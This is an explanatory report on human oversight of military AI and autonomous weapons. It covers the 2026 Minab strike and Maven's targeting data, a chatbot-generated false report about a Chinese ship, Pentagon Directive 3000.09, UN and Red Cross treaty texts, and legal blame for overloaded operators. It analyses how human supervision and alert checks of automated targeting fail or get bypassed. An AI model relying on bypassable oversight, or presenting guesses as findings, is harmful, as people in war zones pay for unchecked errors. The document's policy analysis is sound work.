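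Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May that the investigation was "coming to an end". O'Connor found it still unpublished on 26 November. President Trump had at first blamed Iran. The Associated Press (2026) noted that by early July his administration had not directly accepted responsibility.

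Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. After the strike, the company added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, search for facts that would rule the target out and flag inconsistencies that people have missed. These additions do not prove that the earlier version was at fault, since a company may guard against a mistake it did not cause.

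The new checks should help when two sources conflict and Maven has access to both. They could not have found the 2019 note if it remained in a tool not connected to Maven. The checks also produce more alerts, which a commander in a hurry can still bypass. Reviewers may become less likely to question unflagged entries, as people tend to do when automation is reliable.

Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience such casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He thought AI could speed up these errors if it only copied existing ways of working. He put most weight on checking the results afterwards, because a force that does not assess its strikes cannot know whether its tools are helping. Such checks would not have saved the school, which was hit on the first morning, but they could expose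 other old entries before the 13,000th strike.

### What best explains the Minab strike

The evidence for the four explanations differs a good deal in quality.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bad data | The preliminary inquiry found that the target data were outdated | An analyst had spotted the change in 2019, so better information existed |
| Command policy | Commanders reportedly bypassed alerts, and the Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm staff | The reports of bypassed alerts rely on anonymous sources |
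| Over-reliance on software | Some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence | Known from a second-hand summary, and other officials doubted that technology was the cause |
| Overload | Vetting reportedly shrank from hours to minutes | Nobody has described the workload of the people who reviewed this target |

The best explanation is that bad data put the school on the list and, if CNN's sources are right about the alerts, command policy kept it there.

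The staff cuts strengthen the case against command policy. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that in 2025 the Trump administration ended the Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm. The programme called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. Erfan's summary adds that Central Command's own civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and that no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site. Over three 12-hour days, ten people would have had about 22 minutes for each of 1,000 targets and one person about two minutes, though the larger team might still have missed the site.

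Overload may have affected that one person, or the officers who vetted target lists in minutes. If it did, the policy partly caused it, because commanders decided how many targets to strike on the first day and how many people would check them. The Americans who planned the opening strikes chose when the war would begin, whereas the Vincennes crew had to judge an aircraft that was already approaching.

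### The false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026 an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had used an AI chatbot, which misidentified the cargo. American forces prepared to intercept the ship but called off the operation when officials discovered the mistake. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the case for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

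The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN relied on four anonymous sources and did not learn what the ship was really carrying. One source said the intelligence report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". Central Command did not immediately comment. Keating's *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (2026) says that military planes were already in the air when the error came to light.

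Nobody died, but the possible harm was far greater than that of a mistaken strike on one building. Although boarding a ship is not an attack, American forces could have ended up fighting another nuclear power over cargo that did not exist if the crew had resisted or a Chinese warship had come to help. An operator then judging an approaching Chinese aircraft would have started from a false belief about why it was coming, much as the Vincennes crew expected an attack before Flight 655 took off.

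Keating considers the case a textbook example of automation bias. That is the most likely explanation, though he acknowledges that CNN's report does not show how the analyst used the chatbot or how anyone found the error. It was automation bias if the analyst ignored evidence against the chatbot's answer, but if there was no other evidence, the analyst's mistake was presenting a guess as a finding. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers had always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see the source.

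There is no public evidence that the analyst was overloaded or that a commander ordered anyone to skip a check. Over-reliance on the chatbot therefore explains more of what happened here than at Minab.

Unlike the reviewers of the first day's targets, the officials who stopped the boarding also had only a single ship to deal with, and it would take time to reach. The report had alarmed people across the military, so many of them had reason to ask where it came from. An ordinary entry on a list of 1,000 targets attracts no such attention, and people are much less likely to question a false claim about a naval base that everyone expects to be there.

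## Military rules, treaty talks and responsibility for the operator's error

Military rules require people to exercise judgement over autonomous weapons, but the main American and United Nations texts do not limit operators' workload. Neither sets a maximum number of weapons per operator or a minimum time for reviewing a target. Both have requirements on training, displays and testing, which an armed force could use to set its own limits.

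### What the American directive requires

The Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012. The 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected.

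The directive does not define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for leaving ambiguities in the 2012 text unresolved. The vagueness is useful because a crew with ten seconds to stop a missile cannot deliberate as long as one with two hours to find a radar. But vague wording also makes it hard to prove that a commander has given an operator too much to do.

The directive is more specific about what operators need:

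- The display must make clear which actions the operator has to take and which the weapon will take by itself.
- The armed services must certify that operators have the training to exercise judgement and follow the law of war.
- Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.
- The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the operator intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from the operator.

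The directive's rule on displays addresses the error that Hawley described in the F/A-18 shootdown, when a director ordered launchers to ready without realising that one would fire. The rule on further input could add to the operator's load. If jamming disrupts five munitions at once, the operator may have to respond to all five in the same minute. The directive lets designers make stopping the default, which is safer when the operator has no time to respond.

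A Department of Defense directive lists human error and faulty human–machine interaction among the causes of weapon failure, so designers have to plan for operators' mistakes. Their goal is to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while keeping the weapon effective. The directive gives no figure for an acceptable level.

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development, and three must approve them again before they enter service. The second time, they verify that tests have shown the displays and training are good enough for operators to exercise judgement. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks" do not need this review if they attack only objects. Patriot's automatic mode appears to fit that description.

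The exemption is understandable given the demands of a saturation attack, but it covers the operators who have the least time to think. Although the services must still test these weapons and certify their crews, no senior official has to confirm that a crew under heavy attack can recognise a friendly aircraft.

The directive could already limit workload indirectly, because it requires commanders to use each weapon in a way that matches its testing, certification and operator training. If tests showed that one operator could safely supervise three munitions, and the certification recorded that limit, a commander who gave the operator six would be breaking the directive. If nobody had tested a busy operator, the certification would contain no such limit.

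### The 2026 revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also gives early September as the deadline. Both describe the update as still to come, so the 2023 requirements may have changed since.

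Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary a week after the memorandum to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced operators' ability to exercise judgement. He had some grounds for concern. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, an earlier order requiring AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models implied that the Pentagon would reassess its previous restraints. Shorter tests would probably hurt research on overload first, because researchers need long exercises to find out how a tired crew copes with several problems at once.

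CSIS proposes extending the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon to software that selects targets and directs other weapons. The present directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so it is doubtful how far it protects people who review targets on a screen, as officers did before the strikes on Iran. Even the wider definition might not help them, because it covers software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Software that waits for approval could fall outside it, even if the approver has only a few seconds.

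The same analysis describes the pressure to give each operator more weapons. A typical Ukrainian or Russian attack with one small piloted drone needs three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensors, an engineer and a commander. Armies want to use software to reduce that number. Going from six people per drone to six drones per person would cut the attention available for each drone by a factor of 36. The directive sets no limit on how many drones one person can operate.

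### British, NATO and Australian policy

An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional discussion, compares the wording that Australia's allies use. Britain requires "appropriate human oversight" and NATO requires "appropriate levels of judgment and care", but neither phrase includes a number. Australia's March 2026 policy on military AI requires lawful use, adherence to a set of values and proportionate controls. According to the article, published Australian doctrine does not yet specify for commanders what standard applies when software proposes the target.

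The article illustrates this with a hypothetical case set at 02:47 one morning. An Australian commander receives a recommendation from an ally's software about a target that the ally's staff have watched for 16 hours. The commander has 90 seconds to authorise the strike, including 30 seconds for the legal officer's advice. The commander asks whether to apply Australian standards or the ally's, puts an improvised question to the ally's intelligence staff, and approves the strike. It goes well, but only because the commander's improvised procedure happens to work.

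The software gives its recommendation a confidence of 0.94, and the target is one of seven on a list. If 0.94 means a 94% chance of being right, and the same independent chance applies to all seven, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 35% (1 − 0.94⁷). The commander therefore needs a way to check the recommendations.

The article suggests procedures that units could try. An operator would read out the AI's recommendation, its confidence, the model's name and the source of its data, and the commander would acknowledge each one. A second person would have to authorize riskier strikes. The legal officer would work through five questions, including whether evidence that does not depend on the AI shows that the target is lawful.

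A script gives people less to remember, which should help under mental load. But five questions in 30 seconds leave six seconds for each question and its answer. Nobody can verify a target independently in that time, so the officer can only ask whether someone has already done it. Such procedures would work best if most of the checking happened during the 16 hours before the 90 seconds began.

### The Red Cross proposals

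The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants binding rules on what an autonomous weapon may attack. In August 2026, its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* proposed a ban on weapons that a person's presence can trigger. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not threaten civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire them.

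Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC contrasts these with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a day. The bus is a lawful target while the soldiers are using it, but it may be carrying civilians again by the time a munition finds it.

Both proposals would reduce workload, though neither mentions it. An operator whose munitions can attack only radars never has to decide in a few seconds whether a man on the ground is surrendering. But the rules would not prevent operators from misidentifying objects. The Patriot crews shot down friendly aircraft that they mistook for missiles, which are military by nature.

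### What the UN draft requires of operators

The UN talks take place in a group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (the GGE on LAWS). The group's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December, calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, states "should" achieve this partly by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and "the number of engagements that LAWS can undertake autonomously".

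Under the draft, states should take measures to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". They should also give operators and everyone in the chain of command "appropriate guidance, training and instructions", and provide "understandable human-machine interfaces". The draft doesn't explain how to prevent automation bias, and some remedies that researchers have tested, such as a forced delay, take time that an operator may not have.

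There is no minimum time for the operator to decide. The nearest wording is that weapons should be capable of being "deactivated in a timely manner", which concerns how fast the weapon stops, not how long the operator has to realise that it should. The phrase is followed by "and/or" and alternatives such as self-destruction, so a munition that nobody can call back might comply if it destroys itself after two hours.

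The cap on engagements applies to the weapon rather than the operator, but it would still limit the number of mistaken attacks. If each munition may attack only once, five munitions can carry out at most five mistaken attacks before the crew has to launch more.

Negotiators produced later drafts in June, July and September 2026, and then a final report, according to the document list of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The ICRC welcomed the July draft for keeping detailed measures on human judgement and control, but objected that it dropped an earlier restriction on which objects a weapon may attack. In September, Human Rights Watch (2026) asked negotiators to put the word "human" before both "judgment" and "control".

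| Source | Main requirement | Closest thing to a limit on the operator's load |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Commanders must use the weapon as its testing and certification allow |
| The Cove, on Australian policy | Lawful use and proportionate controls | None for targets that software proposes |
| ICRC | Human control, and no attacks on people | Fewer kinds of target to judge |
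| GGE on LAWS | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Limits on each weapon's area, duration and number of attacks |

Many campaigners and governments prefer the phrase "meaningful human control". According to The Cove, 42 states called for it in a joint statement in September 2025. The phrase has no agreed definition, but its supporters generally mean that a person must understand what the weapon is doing and have a real chance to change it. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots calls automation bias a threat to such control. Of the competing phrases, this one is the hardest to reconcile with overload, because an operator who approves a target after a glance has formally controlled the weapon, but few people would call that control meaningful.

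### The November 2026 review conference

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. On 21 November 2026 their review conference ended without agreement to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The legal news service Jurist reports that major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked the agreement. The expert group will instead draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be binding. States will decide only after the drafting is finished.

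The United States favours voluntary norms. Russia argues that the existing laws of war already govern autonomous weapons, and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Most of the participating governments replied that those laws were not designed for automated targeting decisions. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the call for a binding agreement, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to one. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the compromise a "significant step forward", but the ICRC regretted it and campaigners said it would delay a ban on weapons that attack people.

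Existing law applies to an operator whatever the weapon, as Russia rightly says. But it sets out what people must check before an attack, not how many attacks one person may check at once. A new treaty would fill this gap only if it covered workload, and neither the December draft nor the ICRC's proposals do. A voluntary standard for testing operators under full load might help an overloaded crew more than a binding duty to exercise "context-appropriate" judgement. A binding rule would have other advantages, above all with states that would ignore a voluntary one.

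Writing a single limit into the treaty would be a mistake, because the number of vehicles one person can handle depends so much on the task. States could instead promise to measure the limit for each weapon and keep to it. Other governments would find this hard to verify, since they cannot see how many munitions an operator is supervising.

### Planning an attack or supervising it

Deveraux objects to the "loop" labels because they describe only the last moments of a strike. He argues that the Pentagon should define human judgement across the whole process of an attack. In his view, if staff with the right training and certification plan a lawful attack, they have exercised enough judgement to justify the launch. He proposes a formal qualification to ensure that the soldiers who plan and carry out such attacks are properly trained.

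Others want a person to make each lethal decision, or at least be able to stop it. Reaching Critical Will reports that a few participants in the UN talks wanted the text to emphasise that people must always keep judgement and control over a weapon's critical functions.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) defends this view from his experience of getting such a decision wrong. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan, 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong place, wounding two Rangers.

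Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions in the reports might have helped, but he would still leave the decision to a person. He argues that computers match patterns while soldiers infer intent, for example when judging whether a child crouching at the roadside is playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb.

His example gives more support to having a person who can look properly than to having just any person in the decision, because an operator with five screens and a few seconds for each cannot infer much about a child's intentions. His own mistake does not prove that fatigue was to blame, because every report he had pointed the same way and a rested officer might well have given the same order.

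Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, where there is less clutter. But airspace stops being simple when friendly, civilian and hostile aircraft share it, and the crews of the Vincennes, the Patriot batteries and the Gettysburg were all judging contacts in the sky.

Deveraux's approach calls for judgement during planning, when there is usually the most time for it. A crew planning an attack on the radar in the valley can telephone a neighbouring unit, while a crew watching five munitions may not manage to. But a plan can't account for a patrol that enters the valley an hour later, and planners also make mistakes. The Americans who targeted the school in Minab were working from old data before the war began.

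Planning and human supervision work best together. Suppose that 40 of every 1,000 missions would hit the wrong target without precautions, and that careful planning prevents 30 of those mistakes. If a supervisor then stops 80% of the rest when fresh and 20% when overloaded, 2 mistakes remain in the first case and 8 in the second.

| Safeguard | Wrong attacks, fresh supervisor | Wrong attacks, overloaded supervisor |
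|---|---|---|
| Supervision only | 8 | 32 |
| Planning only | 10 | 10 |
| Both | 2 | 8 |

Overload adds 24 wrong attacks with supervision alone, but six when there is planning as well. The mistakes that survive planning may be harder to spot, so the real benefit of supervision could be smaller. Even so, planning limits the damage from overload, and a supervisor who isn't overloaded catches most of the mistakes that planners missed.

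This suggests that planners using Deveraux's checklist should also state how many weapons each operator will supervise. They should count on the operator to stop a mistaken attack only if tests have shown that a busy operator can do it.

### What the law expects of someone who makes an honest mistake

Under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

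"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time, so the law allows for an operator who is short of time. A crew with ten seconds does not have to do a half-hour check. Lawyers ask what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available then, and overload affects how much of that information a person could take in.

The allowance for rushed decisions could tempt commanders to create the rush themselves. But the duty to verify also applies to the people who plan attacks. A commander who could have waited a day or assigned ten more reviewers had feasible precautions available, even if the reviewer at the screen did not.

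An honest mistake about a target is not usually a war crime, because the crime of attacking civilians depends on what the attacker intended or knew. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the Galić case that recklessness, but not negligence, was enough for this crime. A reckless person knowingly takes a serious, unjustified risk, whereas a negligent person misses a risk that a careful person would have seen. Lawyers dispute whether recklessness is enough at the International Criminal Court, whose statute generally requires intent and knowledge.

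Overload makes people miss things, so most of the errors it causes will look like negligence at worst. An operator who suspected that the target was a weather station but approved it anyway to clear the queue might be reckless. A mistaken attack on friendly forces is generally a matter for military discipline, and American military law can punish service members who carry out their duties negligently.

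Command responsibility makes superiors answerable for crimes by their subordinates that they should have prevented or punished. The Cove traces it to Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I. A commander must act on information that a subordinate is about to break the law. However, a commander can normally be convicted under this doctrine only if the subordinate committed a crime. If an overloaded operator made an honest mistake, there may be no crime for the commander to answer for.

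The commander can still be responsible for their own decisions, such as launching more munitions than the crew could watch. The state is also responsible for violations by its forces, and may owe compensation even when no individual is guilty. Under the December draft of the GGE on LAWS, states would have to ensure individual accountability and investigate possible violations, because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine.

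### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that human operators can shield automated systems from blame, as a car's crumple zone shields the people inside in a crash. When a system fails, the nearest person takes the blame despite having had little control over what happened, while the system and its builders keep their reputations. Her examples include the accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, whose pilots had to take over suddenly when the autopilot disconnected.

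Rules that require a human supervisor but don't give that person time to act can create a "moral crumple zone", in which the supervisor is blamed for a failure they had little control over. A supervisor who is kept busy with other work until the time for a veto runs out cannot do what the rules require. After a mistaken attack, the log would still record that the supervisor could have pressed "abort" and did not.

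Operators may also take the blame voluntarily. Ramos recalls immediately telling his commander that he had made the decision himself and was responsible for it. That was honourable, and he did give the order. But if investigators stopped at his admission, they would never ask why the snipers and the machine-gun team had both been mistaken.

Elish's account does not predict every case. Inquiries into the American shootdowns mostly led to no public punishment, so armed forces sometimes protect the nearest person rather than blaming them. The idea can also be misused, because some operators have time to check, ignore a clear warning and deserve the blame they get.

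The usual reply is that commanders and institutions can share responsibility with the operator. Deveraux wants fixed procedures for reporting and investigating unintended engagements, and suggests a database of mishaps like the one the Pentagon keeps for aviation safety. The findings would go to the people who develop the weapons and train the crews. The article on The Cove proposes that units record each strike that software recommended, with the model's name, its confidence and the checks that people made. The record would be even more useful if it also included how many other targets were waiting and how long the crew had been on duty.

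When responsibility is shared, there is a risk that everyone will blame someone else. Armed forces can reduce this risk by naming a person responsible for each decision, including how many weapons one operator supervises. One person's blame also need not reduce another's. An operator who knowingly approved a doubtful target is still at fault, even if a commander was reckless in overloading that operator.

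### An overloaded operator over the valley

Suppose tests have shown that one operator can safely supervise three of the radar-hunting munitions. A commander assigns six to one operator, all set to wait for permission before attacking. The enemy starts jamming, the operator reports falling behind, and the commander says to carry on. One munition then detects a radar. The operator looks at the picture for five seconds, approves the attack and turns to the next message. The target is a civilian weather radar, and the attack kills a technician.

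The operator made an honest mistake, and nothing here suggests recklessness. Looking for five seconds may still fall short of doing everything feasible, since the munition could have circled while the operator looked again. The operator can answer that five other munitions needed attention, which is a fair but perhaps incomplete defence against a charge of negligence.

The commander had more time than the operator, knew the tested limit and had received a warning. The commander's order to carry on therefore looks closer to recklessness than the operator's approval of the target does. Command responsibility might not apply, because the operator probably committed no crime, but the commander's own duty to take feasible precautions would.

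If the operator becomes a moral crumple zone, the inquiry will find a failure to verify the target, send the operator for retraining and give the next operator six munitions. The next operator is then likely to make the same mistake. Changing one fact at a time alters who deserves the blame:

| Changed fact | Operator | Commander and institution |
|---|---|---|
| The operator noticed a "weather station" label and approved anyway | Probably reckless | The commander still answers for the overload |
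| The operator never reported falling behind | Little change, since overloaded people may not realise it | The commander could still count the munitions |
| Nobody had tested how many munitions one person can supervise | Little change | Less blame for the commander, more for the officials who fielded the weapon |
| The radar was guiding missiles at friendly aircraft | A quick approval is easier to justify | Using six munitions may be justified if no other operator was available |

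The operator could also have refused the fourth munition, and the article on The Cove reminds military readers that they "can say no". But this relies on the most junior person to object before the trouble starts, when six munitions may still seem manageable. Control software could instead block anyone from assigning a fourth munition to one operator without a named commander's approval. That safeguard would not depend on anyone's courage, and it would record who made the decision.
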